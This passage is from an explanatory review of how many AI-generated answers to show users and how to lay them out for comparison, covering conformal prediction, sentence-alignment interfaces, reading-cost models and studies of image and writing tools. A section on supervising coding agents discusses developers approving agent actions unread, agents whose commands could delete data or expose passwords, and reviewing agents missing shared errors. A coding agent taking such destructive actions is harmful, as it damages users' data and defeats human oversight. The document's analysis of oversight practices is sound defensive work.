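However, the score counted only the best option an agent offered, so it reflected how well the agent served a user only if that user read every option and chose the best one. An agent that offered the entire list would have scored perfectly and left all the work to the user. GPT-4o also drew out only 15 percent of its users' preferences when it could offer several options, compared with 27 percent when it could offer one. Qian and colleagues attribute the higher scores mostly to guessing and covering more possibilities. The models are now old, and newer ones may guess better with one option, but an agent that can offer five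 hotels still has less reason to ask whether the user needs parking.

### Letting the number follow the model's uncertainty

Showing a fixed number of answers gives users too many when the model's uncertainty is very low and too few when it is very high. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for adjusting the number. It is simplest to use when the possible answers form a list, such as the species that a bird in a photograph might belong to.

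Developers run the model on perhaps 1,000 photographs whose species they know and record the probability it gave to the correct species. They then find a threshold that about 90 percent of these probabilities reach. If the threshold is 0.10, the system shows every species with a probability of at least 0.10 for a new photograph. The user sees one species if the model's probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, but three if they are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. With a small correction for sample size, the species shown will include the right one at least 90 percent of the time, as long as the new photographs resemble the old ones.

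*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested conformal prediction sets, which vary in size, in a randomised trial. People were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. People can use the size of a set to judge when to rely on the model and when to look more carefully.

The benefit of showing prediction sets depends on the task. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), the sets did no better than the model's top label or top few labels when images were easy, and sometimes did worse. They helped with images unlike those the model had trained on, especially when the sets were small. A study of 2,751 people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024)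 found that they did better when the system only let them choose from the set, apparently because they overruled the model too often when they could.

A speech or a travel plan doesn't come from a fixed list, so *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method by having the model write one answer after another, dropping poor ones and near-duplicates. The model stops when the set is likely to contain at least one acceptable answer. Developers set this stopping rule using past examples of which answers people accepted. This works well for facts, but for matters of taste the guarantee holds only on average, so sets that satisfy 90 percent of users may regularly fail the same 10 percent.

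### Why raters usually compare two answers

The people who rate answers for preference training usually see two at a time. That isn't good evidence for showing users two, because raters are teaching a model about many prompts, while a user wants one good answer to their own.

Ranking more answers at a time gives more information for the same amount of reading. In an hour, a rater can read 36 answers of 400 words each, enough for 18 pairs or four rankings of nine. The pairs give 18 comparisons, while the four rankings give 144, because each ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Many of these are redundant, since a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C, but the four rankings still convey up to 74 bits, compared with 18 for the pairs.

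That count leaves out the work of ranking. Sorting nine answers can take 19 or more comparisons, and the rater can't keep nine long texts in mind, so they will have to reread some. Pairs also cover 18 prompts instead of four. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave this wider range of prompts as their main reason for using pairs in *Llama 2*, their paper on how Meta trained its model. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap so much that when Ouyang and colleagues treated each one as a separate training example, their reward model learned the particular answers too closely and did worse on new ones. Pairs also suit the usual formula for reward models, which compares two answers.

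### Setting the number

A designer can combine these results in four steps.

1. Generate more answers than the user will see, perhaps eight, and have software group those that differ only in wording. Keep one from each group. If there is only one group, show one answer.
2. Estimate how long each answer takes to read, at about 240 words a minute.
3. Estimate how long the user would be willing to spend to get an answer one standard deviation better, which is roughly the step from an ordinary answer to one of the best in six. This measures the stakes. Halve it to allow for imperfect judgement, unless the user is an expert.
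4. Multiply the result by 0.56 for the second answer, 0.28 for the third, 0.18 for the fourth, 0.13 for the fifth and 0.10 for the sixth. Stop before the first answer for which the product is less than the reading time.

The table shows the results for an ordinary user when the answers are independent.

| Length of each answer | A better answer is worth 5 minutes | Worth 20 minutes | Worth 2 hours |
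|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 7 | over 10 | over 10 |
| 400 words | 1 | 4 | over 10 |
| 3,000 words | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the answers have three-quarters of their variation in common, the seven in the table becomes four, and the four and the three both become two. Numbers above ten mean little, because a model is unlikely to produce that many independent answers and few people would read them all carefully. Users who are in a hurry or new to the subject are more easily overloaded, which is another reason to show them fewer answers. Highlighting the differences between answers can shorten the reading and so justify showing more, while a more detailed prompt may leave fewer differences to choose between.

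The designer can also let users decide when to stop. Suppose a perfect judge with a reading cost of 0.15 sees one answer at a time and can ask for another. Their best strategy is to accept the first answer in the top quarter. They read four answers on average but end up with 0.67 after reading costs, compared with 0.43 for a fixed set of four, because they read another answer only when the earlier ones weren't good enough.

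This strategy requires people to know what a top-quarter answer looks like, and the music dictionary experiment showed how hard it can be to judge one thing alone. A reasonable compromise for the retirement speech is to show two clearly different drafts and a button for another. Someone who likes the second draft finishes reading in under four minutes, and someone who likes neither at least has a better idea of what to ask for.

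## Presenting answers so that people can compare and check them

Four 400-word drafts of a retirement speech take almost seven minutes to read. Users spend much of that time on repetition, because drafts from one prompt tend to share an opening, a list of achievements and a closing toast. Software can find the repetition before the user starts reading, so that the user can concentrate on the differences.

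### Ways to shorten the reading

| Layout | What the user sees | Work it saves | What the user may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned sentences | Matching sentences from all the answers together | Hunting through each answer for the same part | How a sentence fits into its own answer |
| Highlighted text | Full answers, with repeated or unusual wording in colour | Rereading repeated passages | A small change inside a repeated passage |
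| Grouping by dimension | A table with a row for each feature, such as price | Keeping the features in memory | Anything that has no row |
| Summary of disagreement | A short list of the points on which answers differ | Reading the parts that agree | Errors that all the answers share |
| Detail on demand | A short gist of each answer, which opens into the full text | Reading answers that the gist already rules out | Problems that the gist leaves out |

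Reading matching sentences only once can save a lot of time. Suppose ten answers have 20 sentences each, with 20 words in a sentence, and 12 sentences in every answer have a match in all the others. The user can read those 12 once and the other eight in each answer, for a total of 92 sentences instead of 200. This takes under eight minutes instead of 17. Detail on demand could save more time. Ten gists of 25 words take about a minute to read, and two full answers take another 3 minutes 20 seconds.

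Grouping facts by dimension helps readers' memory more than their speed. For the three travel plans described earlier, a table with four rows and three columns keeps all twelve facts on the screen.

These estimates assume that the software matches and summarises the text correctly, and that users trust it enough not to check.

### Aligning sentences across dozens of answers

Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, built an interface for reading dozens of answers at once. Its main method, Positional Diction Clustering, looks for sentences that use similar words at a similar point in different answers:

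1. The software splits every answer into sentences and puts each sentence in a group of its own.
2. It scores every pair of sentences for similarity. It counts the words in each sentence that also appear in the other, adds the two counts, and divides by the total number of words in both.
3. It works through the pairs, starting with the most similar. It merges the groups that contain the two sentences if the sentences are similar enough and come at about the same point in their answers. At least 70 percent of the sentences in the merged group must come from different answers.
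4. It puts the groups in order of their average position. A sentence with no match stays on its own.

"The gas keeps the filament from burning" and "The gas stops the filament burning out" have seven words each and share five, so the pair scores 10/14, or 0.71. "An inert atmosphere prevents combustion" makes the same point but shares no words with either, so the method wouldn't match it.

Users can view the groups in two layouts. The grid shows the full answers side by side, with matching sentences in the same colour. The interleaved layout lists matching sentences one under another and greys out each word that repeats the word in the same place on the line above.

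The team tested the interface with 24 graduate students and compared it with a plain list of answers. In one task, the students chose and edited one of nine versions of an email. The new interface made no clear difference, probably because people could read all nine emails in a few minutes.

In the other task, students had ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They found more differences with the new interface, and most said it made the task easier. But they spent longer, 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8, and did not report less cognitive load. In pilot tests, some people had wanted to give up after about eight minutes. The interface may therefore have helped partly by keeping people working on a tiring task for longer.

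Gero and colleagues also watched people use the interface for their own work in eight case studies, with up to 100 answers on the screen. One person generated 50 business ideas of about 350 words each, which would take more than an hour to read. She used the highlighted words to see each idea's topic, then looked more closely at ideas with a common theme. Another person, who was rewriting an outline, used the interleaved layout as a "shopping cart" and picked the best version of each sentence.

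A journalist's prompt failed in one of 50 answers, which mattered because she wanted to build it into a web application. If a prompt fails 2 percent of the time, a user has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the problem in five answers and a 64 percent chance in 50.

Highlighting similar sentences worked badly for stories and poems, where the answers had so little in common that the software highlighted nothing. Sentences marked as similar can also differ in ways that matter. A participant studying trademark disputes looked for changes of a single adjective within a group of similar sentences, since one adjective could affect a case. One of the students stopped reading a sentence when its colour showed that it resembled an earlier one, a habit that could cause a lawyer to miss such a change.

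Several people in the case studies hesitated to look at many answers until a researcher suggested it, and most then found uses for them. The participant with the trademark task still didn't want more than 20. The researchers had recruited these people through their own contacts and sat with them as they worked, so ordinary users may be less willing to try.

### Ten answers compared with one

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested whether seeing several answers changes how people regard a model. Each of the 19 participants got one question, such as who invented the lightbulb or how to keep a healthy work-life balance. They saw GPT-4's output in three versions: one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with matching sentences in the same colour. After each version, they filled in questionnaires about their workload,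 trust in the system and how human it seemed.

None of the questionnaires, including the one on workload, showed a significant difference between the three versions. Swoopes and colleagues still argue that anyone who engages thoroughly with ten answers must have a higher workload than someone reading one, and they suspect that participants didn't do so. The study was also small, with only four or five people for each question, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

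In interviews, people said they had treated agreement between the answers as a sign of accuracy. One participant, who kept getting the same main answer about the density of Jupiter, said they wouldn't even check Google. But agreement can mislead. Another question was a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. In one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira, the woman the puzzle most plainly rules out, since it states that she is the oldest child in her family.

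The participants didn't have to act on what they read, so the study can't show whether seeing ten answers helped them rely on the model at the right times. Current models would probably solve this puzzle every time. Their answers therefore disagree less often than GPT-4's did, so users get fewer warnings of a mistake, and it is harder to notice when the answers agree but are wrong.

### Splitting answers into claims

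In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed an interface for people who compare two answers for preference training. A language model breaks each sentence into claims with one piece of information each. For example, a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. The software then fades claims barely related to the user's question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. The original text stays available alongside the claims.

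In an online study, 160 people each made five comparisons with the tool and five without it. Their choices matched the preferred answer in an existing set of human ratings 66.3 percent of the time with the tool and 61.6 percent without it. Guessing would give 50 percent. The tool's advantage was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, when people were less than fully certain of their choice.

Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with the tool, so people make one more matching choice in every 21 comparisons and spend about six extra minutes doing so. That may be worthwhile for a company that will train a model on the results. The benefit to a user is less clear, because "accuracy" here means agreeing with someone else's preference, and a person choosing a speech for a friend has no reason to match the consensus.

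Shi and colleagues also had 36 people try the tool with one feature missing. Accuracy was 66.7 percent with the full version, 65.7 percent without the lines and 63.0 percent without the fading. Each figure comes from 108 comparisons, too few to show that either feature improved accuracy, though people rated the full version the most useful.

Claims preserve facts better than style. A funny draft of the retirement speech and a dull one might both produce the claims "She joined in 1998" and "She organised the office move". The team says the tool isn't suited to judging tone or coherence, and one participant warned that the analysis could mislead people who didn't also read the whole text.

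### Opening the detail only when it is needed

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and few users would read all of it. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to divide this reasoning into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer. Users saw a one-sentence summary of each phase and could click through to smaller steps and then to the original text.

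Eighteen people tried two versions of this display and a plain text version. They described the model's strategy better with the displays. Their median workload score was 12.5 for the version that filled the screen with expandable blocks and 20.5 for plain text. But they didn't finish significantly faster, perhaps because they spent time exploring and clicking.

The displays also didn't help people judge whether the final answer was right. Seventeen of the 18 judged correctly with plain text, and 16 or 17 did with the displays. The problems were easy enough for people to solve themselves, so there was little room for improvement. The study doesn't show whether an overview would help someone find a mistake they couldn't have spotted without one.

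Interfaces can also let users choose how much detail they get. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people a slider that set answers about science to one of five levels of complexity. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct.

The team then asked several models to write the five levels for 98 scientific questions. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased the share of jargon from each level to the next for only 46 percent of the questions. Newer models may do better, but designers should still check that each setting matches its label. Otherwise the user has to read two versions to find out that they are equally difficult.

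### The pull of the middle option

Layout can affect which option people choose as well as how long they take. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which they liked most. The posters ranged from minimal to busy. When a set covered the full range, people chose one of the two middle posters 56 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random picks.

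Chen and Jiao suggest that people form an impression of the average poster and drift towards it without noticing. They compared the wide sets with narrow ones, in which all the posters looked similar, and found that people picked the same two middle posters only 34 percent of the time. But four of the eight posters in a narrow set were in the middle of the range, and they counted only two of them. If people chose the other two just as often, the figure for all four would be 68 percent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that variety pushes people towards the middle.

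The 56 percent figure is more solid, although it has simpler explanations. People may avoid extremes on purpose, as Chen and Jiao acknowledge, or moderately busy posters may look better. The researchers also made the posters by hand to control how much they differed, so the result may not apply to posters made by an image model.

A cautious designer could show options a few at a time, a remedy Chen and Jiao propose. If users see only two clearly different drafts, they can't default to a middle one.

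### Why a better edit can be refused

Users of writing and coding tools often judge a change to something they already have. A large change may be better than a small one and still be too much work to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, express this as

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ·g(d)])

Here ΔV is how much the user thinks the change improves the work, and d is the distance between the current version and the proposed one. The function g converts distance into checking effort, ρ is how much weight this user gives that effort, and κ is how consistently the user follows the balance between improvement and effort. The function σ converts the result into a probability, using the same formula as reward models.

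Suppose a model can edit an essay in two ways. The distance d of an edit is the number of paragraphs it changes, with g(d) = d², ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1.

| Edit | Improvement | Paragraphs changed | Penalty | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Large | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5% |

The large edit is two and a half times as good as the small one, but the user will almost certainly refuse it. Offering the large edit improves the essay by 0.2 on average, compared with 1.6 for the small edit.

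Splitting the large edit into four one-paragraph edits, each worth 1.25, would raise each edit's chance of acceptance to 68 percent. The average total improvement would then be 3.4. Splitting works only if each paragraph is an improvement by itself. When an edit reorganises an argument, accepting half of it could leave the essay worse.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the penalty. If checking effort grew in proportion to the number of paragraphs, the penalty for the large edit would be 2 instead of 8, and the user would accept it 95 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues cite older psychology research to support a penalty that rises with distance, but they didn't measure its shape in people.

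Their model also implies that refusals can be useful. In one of their examples, the user is equally likely to accept or refuse a change at a distance of 2. But the assistant learns most about the user's tolerance for large changes by proposing one at a distance of about 3, where the user would accept fewer than one in five. An assistant that offers only safe edits would never learn that a user would accept bigger ones. However, the model doesn't account for the user's annoyance, and people might switch off an assistant that kept proposing edits they didn't want.

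All the evidence comes from simulation. When checking was hard, an assistant that planned with this formula got 52 percent of simulated users to their preferred goal, compared with 22 percent for the best simpler method. When checking was easy, it had no advantage. The simulated users followed the same formula the assistant assumed, so the test doesn't show that people behave this way.

### Supervising several agents

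When people can't easily check something, they sometimes approve it unread. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which often ask permission before they run a command or open a file. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

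Reviewing the finished code doesn't make up for approving an agent's actions unread, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the program. In the survey, developers who knew of security incidents approved actions unread more often than developers who didn't. They may have used agents more, but the survey can't establish whether that explains the difference.

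Most of the developers said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gives two reasons. Developers lose touch with code they haven't written, which makes even simple faults harder to trace. They also feel they must review everything again after each fix, because the agent may have changed other parts too.

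Marking what changed between versions of an answer reduces rereading. A 3,000-word research report that needs three rounds of fixes takes 50 minutes to read if the user rereads all of it each time. If each fix changes 300 words and the user rereads only those words, which the software marks, the total falls to about 16 minutes. However, the user may then miss an unchanged paragraph that a fix has made wrong.

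Running several agents at once gives the user more to read. If each agent delivers one 3,000-word report an hour, reading the reports from four agents takes 50 minutes of every hour, and five produce more than one person can read. A better dashboard doesn't remove this limit. *ParallelPilot* (2026) interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents in parallel, then tested a control panel with 16. It concludes that making agents easier to coordinate and monitor does not in itself make their work easier to verify.

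Studies of review time and missed errors mostly predate current coding agents. Wu and colleagues cite research in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from the coding assistant Copilot. In another study they cite, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Today's agents make fewer mistakes, but they produce far more code for each person to check.

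The best-known evidence on fatigue is a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, reported in the Harvard Business Review article *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). The article defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Some workers described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog and slower decisions. Among those who used AI, 14 percent said they had experienced brain fry, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). ITPro reports 18 percent for software development and 26 percent for marketing.

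Particle News reports that workers with brain fry made 39 percent more major errors, and that perceived productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell with more. These findings come from people's accounts of their own work at one point in time. Someone with a stressful job may use more tools, tire more and make more mistakes without the tools being the cause. The 14 percent figure also includes anyone who had ever felt this way, so it doesn't show how many were struggling at the time.

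In the article, workers who used AI to replace routine tasks had lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue, possibly because the routine tasks had given them a rest between harder ones.

### When summaries and automatic checks replace reading

Many developers have stopped trying to read everything. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers handed review to other agents more than any other part of supervision. Some set up automatic checks, and some read the code only after agents had reviewed it several times. There is a good case for this, because automatic tests aren't affected by fatigue and can check every change overnight. A person who reads only what the tests can't settle may find more problems than someone who skims everything.

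It is hard to tell which faulty changes the automatic checks have missed. Suppose agents make 100 changes, ten of them faulty, and the checks catch eight of the ten. The other 92 changes all carry the same green tick, including the two that are faulty. A developer who reads ten of these at random has only a 21 percent chance of finding at least one of the two faults. Random reading is still worthwhile if the developer does it for many batches, because it then shows how often the checks miss faults.

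Checks also miss errors their designers didn't think to test for. The report on bleeding in the lungs, for instance, would have passed a check of its citations. A reader would have spotted the mistake in seconds from a summary that mentioned the lungs, but not from one that read only "the drug reduces bleeding." It may therefore help to begin every summary with the question as the agent understood it.

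A reviewing agent may miss the same errors as the agent it reviews, especially if both run on the same model. A developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* said that "agents and humans catch different types of errors", which is a reason to use both as reviewers. Developers also did some of the supervision themselves so that they would keep understanding their own projects. Someone who has read only summaries for six months will find it hard to step in when the checks fail.

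Some safeguards don't require users to read anything. For example, an agent without access to the customer database can't delete it, even if someone carelessly approves the deletion. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, developers asked for firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo actions in more than half of the responses.

### Signs of overload that a designer can log

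Because questionnaires can miss overload, records of what users do are more useful.

Skipped answers are the easiest sign to log. For example, a user who had a 400-word answer open for only 15 seconds can't have read or even skimmed it. Designers can also find a cut-off in their own data. Wu and colleagues noticed that completion times for their survey fell into a fast cluster and a slow one. They fitted a curve to each and discarded responses faster than about 13 minutes, the point at which a response was equally likely to belong to either cluster. The same method could separate quick approvals from real reviews.

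Users may skip answers because they are happy with the first one. It is more worrying if they skip a larger share as the set grows and then ask for new answers.

Shuffling the answers makes it easier to tell whether users choose the first one because of its position. In the email study, the most likely phrases came first, so users could have chosen them for their position or their content. With four answers in random order, each position should get about 25 percent of the choices if position doesn't matter. If the first position gets more than about 31 percent of 200 choices, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and some users are probably taking whatever comes first.

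Designers can directly test whether users check drafts by putting a wrong date into a few of them, recording whether users notice, and correcting it before anyone uses the text. For coding agents, the test could be a request to open a password file that the task doesn't need, which the software blocks even if the developer approves it. Designers should tell users that such tests happen, even though this may make users more careful than usual.

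A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share a user catches. A user who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true rate from 39 to 78 percent. Large drops are easier to detect. If a developer catches 18 of 20 while supervising two agents and 10 of 20 while supervising five, chance probably doesn't explain the drop, and the developer should run fewer agents.

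## Dividing the effort between describing and choosing

Users can get by with fewer answers if they describe what they want in more detail, because each answer is then likely to be closer to it. Someone who asks for a warm, five-minute retirement speech without golf jokes may need only one or two drafts, while someone who types "write a retirement speech" may have to look through ten. A designer therefore has to decide how much describing and how much choosing to ask of users.

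Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) built a mathematical model of this decision in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*. They had shopping assistants in mind, but the model fits any system that takes a request and returns some options.

### The model

In the model, a user's taste is an arrow of length 1 in a space with d dimensions, and every product is another such arrow. A product suits a user if the two arrows point in similar directions. The model uses these symbols:

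- d is the number of independent ways in which tastes differ.
- h is the user's taste and θ is a product. Their match, h·θ, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites.
- m is the user's message, an arrow that points roughly towards h. Its alignment, ρ, is the typical match between m and h, from 0 for an empty message to nearly 1 for an excellent one.
- n is the number of options the system shows.
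- λ_c and λ_s are the prices the user pays, in effort, for each unit of information conveyed by describing and by choosing.

The user sends a message, the system returns n options, and the user picks the best one. The payoff is

max(h·θ₁, …, h·θₙ) − λ_c D − λ_s log n

The first term is how well the best option matches the user's taste. D is the amount of information in the message, measured by how far the message shifts the system's probabilities for that taste. The last term is the effort of searching, based on the information gained by learning which of n equally likely options is best.

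This way of measuring effort comes from rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention* that the theory assumes people can't process all the available information but can choose what to attend to. They weigh better decisions against the mental effort of making them. In the standard version, that effort is proportional to the uncertainty they remove.

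### Sampling and leaning

The best policy depends on how the system turns a message into options. It can sample, drawing each option at random from the tastes that are likely given the message, which Dong and colleagues expect a generative model to do by default. Alternatively, it can use a method they call tilting, in which every option follows the message to the same degree and the options vary at random in other respects. If the system shows only one option, it should follow the message as closely as possible and return its best guess. With more options, it should spread them further apart.

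The formulas are simplest when d is very large, so the figures for 15 dimensions in this section are rough. A message with alignment ρ conveys about

(d − 2)/2 × log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)) bits

For an alignment of 0.7, that is 6.5 × 0.97, or about 6.3 bits. A system that returns its best guess then scores 0.7. One random draw scores about 0.49, or 0.7 squared, because the user's taste and the draw each differ from the message independently.

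Without a message, the system can only show random products and let the user choose. The number needed for a match of 0.7 is about

(1/(1 − 0.7²))^(d/2) = 1.96^7.5 = 156

Picking one of 156 options conveys 7.3 bits. Choosing does worse in an exact calculation for 15 dimensions, where the best of 156 random options scores only about 0.63 on average and reaching 0.7 takes about 500 options. In that calculation, the message needs about 7 bits instead of 6.3.

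The paper's example for 15 dimensions also needs correcting. It reports a best set size of 15 options, but its growth rate of 0.15 per dimension implies e^(0.15 × 15), or about 9.5 options.

### When a mix is best

With sampling, the best policy can be a mix of describing and choosing. If describing takes too much effort compared with choosing, the user should skip the message. With the best possible leaning, and in the limit of many dimensions, the user should rely entirely on whichever takes less effort.

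The formulas for leaning show why. The match of the best option works out as

√(1 − e^(−2I/d))

where I is the total information from the message and the choice together, D + log n, using natural logarithms. A bit from describing and a bit from choosing raise the match by the same amount, so there is no reason to buy the more expensive kind. Sampling breaks this equality because random draws waste part of the message, and having several draws to choose from recovers some of the loss.

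The table covers a case with 15 dimensions in which describing takes 30 percent less effort than choosing (λ_s = 1/15 and λ_c = 0.7/15).

| Policy | Alignment of the message | Options | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, describing only | 0.81 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Sampling, choosing only | 0 | 37 | 0.38 |
| Sampling, best mix | 0.57 | 9 | 0.39 |
| Leaning, describing only | 0.71 | 1 | 0.46 |

Mixing describing and choosing is only slightly better than choosing alone. Dong and colleagues likewise find that mixing helps noticeably only in a narrow range of cases, where describing takes somewhat less effort than choosing. In this example, a system gains much more by making better use of the user's message than by finding the perfect number of options.

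Current chat models probably fall between sampling and leaning, because preference training has already shifted their random draws towards answers that raters liked.

### Reading time grows faster than the model assumes

The search cost in the model grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 10 options to 100 only doubles it, but reading time grows in proportion to n. At the average speed that Brysbaert found, 156 answers of 400 words each would take more than four hours to read, and 15 would take 25 minutes. In the model, the search cost for 15 answers is more than half the search cost for 156.

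Maćkowiak and colleagues say it is reasonable to measure effort by the amount of information processed when people can ask any question they like or know where to look, such as a manager who reads only the important lines of each CV. The measure fits badly when people have to inspect things one by one. Telling whether a picture contains 49 or 51 balls is much harder than telling 10 from 90, although both tasks have two possible answers. Similarly, two nearly identical drafts are harder to choose between than two very different ones, but this measure assigns the same effort to both choices.

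Laboratory evidence also counts against the simple formula. In Dean and Neligh's *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), people adjusted their attention when rewards changed, as the theory predicts, but their behaviour didn't fit the assumption that effort rises in direct proportion to the information gained.

Research on computer menus suggests that a logarithm might work when users remember where an item is. Sears and Shneiderman (1994), in *Split Menus*, proposed that the time to select a familiar item grows with the logarithm of its position, because users move straight to it. When the item is unfamiliar, they proposed, users scan down the list, so the time grows in proportion to the item's position. They offered evidence for this from pull-down menus. A model's answers are new every time, so users have to scan them.

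If reading time is proportional to n, the all-or-nothing result no longer holds, even for a system that leans perfectly. The second option adds one bit, but the next bit takes two more options, the one after that takes four, and so on. Choosing therefore starts cheap and becomes expensive, while the price of describing stays roughly level until the user runs out of things they can easily say. The nth option adds about 1.44/n bits, so the user should stop at about

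n = 1.44 × (time to describe one more bit ÷ time to read one more option)

The time a user takes to describe one bit of information varies a great deal. The table's assumed time is 6 seconds if the user can settle something useful by tapping yes or no, 28 seconds if they have to type an answer, and five minutes if they struggle to put their taste into words. Considering a phrase takes about 0.8 seconds, judging by the difference between one and three suggestions in the email study by Buschek and colleagues.

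| Each option | 6 seconds per bit | 28 seconds per bit | 5 minutes per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | 11 | 50 | over 100 |
| 50-word passage | 1 | 3 | 35 |
| 400-word answer | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3,000-word report | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The larger numbers leave out fatigue and apply only if the options really differ. The table also compares choosing only with describing, so a user who is already satisfied should stop sooner. Even so, for long texts it is better to describe more or answer a question first, and to leave choosing for what the user can't easily say. For phrases and pictures, looking at another option takes less time than answering almost any question.

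Dong and colleagues similarly conclude that, because reviewing several research reports would take so long, the user should put the effort into writing a precise request and receive one report.

### Users who misjudge or change their minds

The model assumes that users always find the best option. Suppose instead that a user's impression of what they like has an alignment of only 0.5 with what would suit them. In the model, their average match would then not exceed about 0.5, however many random options they looked through.

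A user who is wrong about their own taste will both describe it and choose by it wrongly, so this error doesn't favour either method. Tiredness and skimming affect choosing more. For example, a user can write a careful request in the morning and still pick carelessly among ten drafts in the afternoon.

The model also assumes that the user has a fixed taste and knows it. Dong and colleagues use window shopping as their example of choosing without describing, because people who aren't sure what they want find it very hard to describe. But these people may not recognise the best option either, and the payoff formula leaves out the benefit of forming a preference while looking.

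The model covers only one message and one set of options, but users can also choose over several rounds, as they did with the image system APPO. If the first round offers three pictures and each later round offers the last chosen picture with two new variations, four rounds can distinguish up to 3⁴ = 81 outcomes. The user looks at nine different pictures, whereas showing every outcome in a single set would take 81.

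### Evidence from pictures

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, compared choosing in rounds with rewriting prompts. They first measured how well people could steer image models with prompts alone. Each of 277 people had five attempts to get a model to reproduce each picture they were shown. The same model had made the original picture, so it could produce it.

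People who rated the results said they would be dissatisfied with 60 percent of them. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. To see how much people learned from their attempts, the team had a language model rewrite the first prompt without seeing any pictures. With the same number of attempts, these rewrites produced 52 percent of the improvement that people achieved. Much of the benefit of rewriting therefore came from having several tries.

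In a second experiment with 500 people, some rewrote their prompts and others chose between their current picture and two variations. One version of the choosing system made random variations. Another was trained on simulated users to set the size of the variations at each stage. The table shows how much more similar to the target the last picture was than the first, on average, according to an automatic measure.

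| Method | Ordinary pictures | Patterns on tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Choosing, random variations | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Choosing, trained variations | 0.053 | 0.072 |

Choosing with trained variations improved the pictures more than twice as much as rewriting did. The advantage was slightly larger for the tile patterns, which the team included because they are hard to describe.

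This experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The image models also caused some of the trouble with prompts. In the first experiment, 54 percent of people's first prompts described the target better than they described the picture the model made from them. As with APPO, a newer image model might narrow the gap, but it won't help someone who can't find words for a pattern.

In a similar task, Vafa and colleagues also asked 62 people to get a language model to rewrite a news headline in a particular style. Raters were very satisfied with only 17 percent of the results, and the last attempt was closer to the target headline than the first only about half the time. But participants weren't allowed to use any words from the target headline, a restriction that ordinary users don't face. The team didn't test choosing for headlines, so the advantage they found for choosing applies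 only to pictures.

### Evidence from writing

For text, the closest comparison is an older experiment with GPT-3. In *Choice Over Control*, Dang, Goller and colleagues (2023) had 129 people write five short texts each, at about five minutes per text. Participants could press a key to have the model continue their sentence. Depending on the version, they saw one suggestion or three, with or without a box for instructions such as "suggest a place". They wrote one of the five texts without suggestions.

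When people saw one suggestion and had no box for typing instructions, they accepted the suggestion 45 percent of the time. Adding the box raised this to 65 percent. When they saw three suggestions, they accepted one 74 percent of the time, and adding the box made no difference. Instructions helped only when there was little to choose from, as one would expect if describing and choosing are substitutes. If each suggestion had an independent 45 percent chance of being acceptable, at least one of three would be acceptable 83 percent of the time. The actual figure was probably lower because GPT-3 sometimes repeated itself within a list.

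In their comments, 75 people said they preferred several suggestions and 23 preferred one. The instruction box had 21 people in favour and 24 against. When the box was available, people used it for about one request in five, and their instructions averaged two and a half words.

Dang and colleagues suggest that people found it easier to recognise a good suggestion than to think of an instruction, or that they settled for a suggestion that was good enough. Writing an instruction also interrupted their work, because they had to shift their attention from the story to the system. One participant wrote that it was often "just as difficult to think of the instruction" as to write the text.

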